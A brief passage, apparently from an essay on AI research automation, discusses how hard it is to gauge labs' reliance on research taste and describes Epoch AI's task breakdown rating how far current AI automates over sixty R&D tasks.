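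Even a reliable measure of research taste wouldn't show how much a lab needs it. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research and how much consists of improving a known score. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* begins to address that question by dividing the work into more than sixty tasks and rating from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates each one. The ratings are Epoch's own judgments, and estimating a whole lab's speedup from them would also require knowing how much time its researchers spend on each task.
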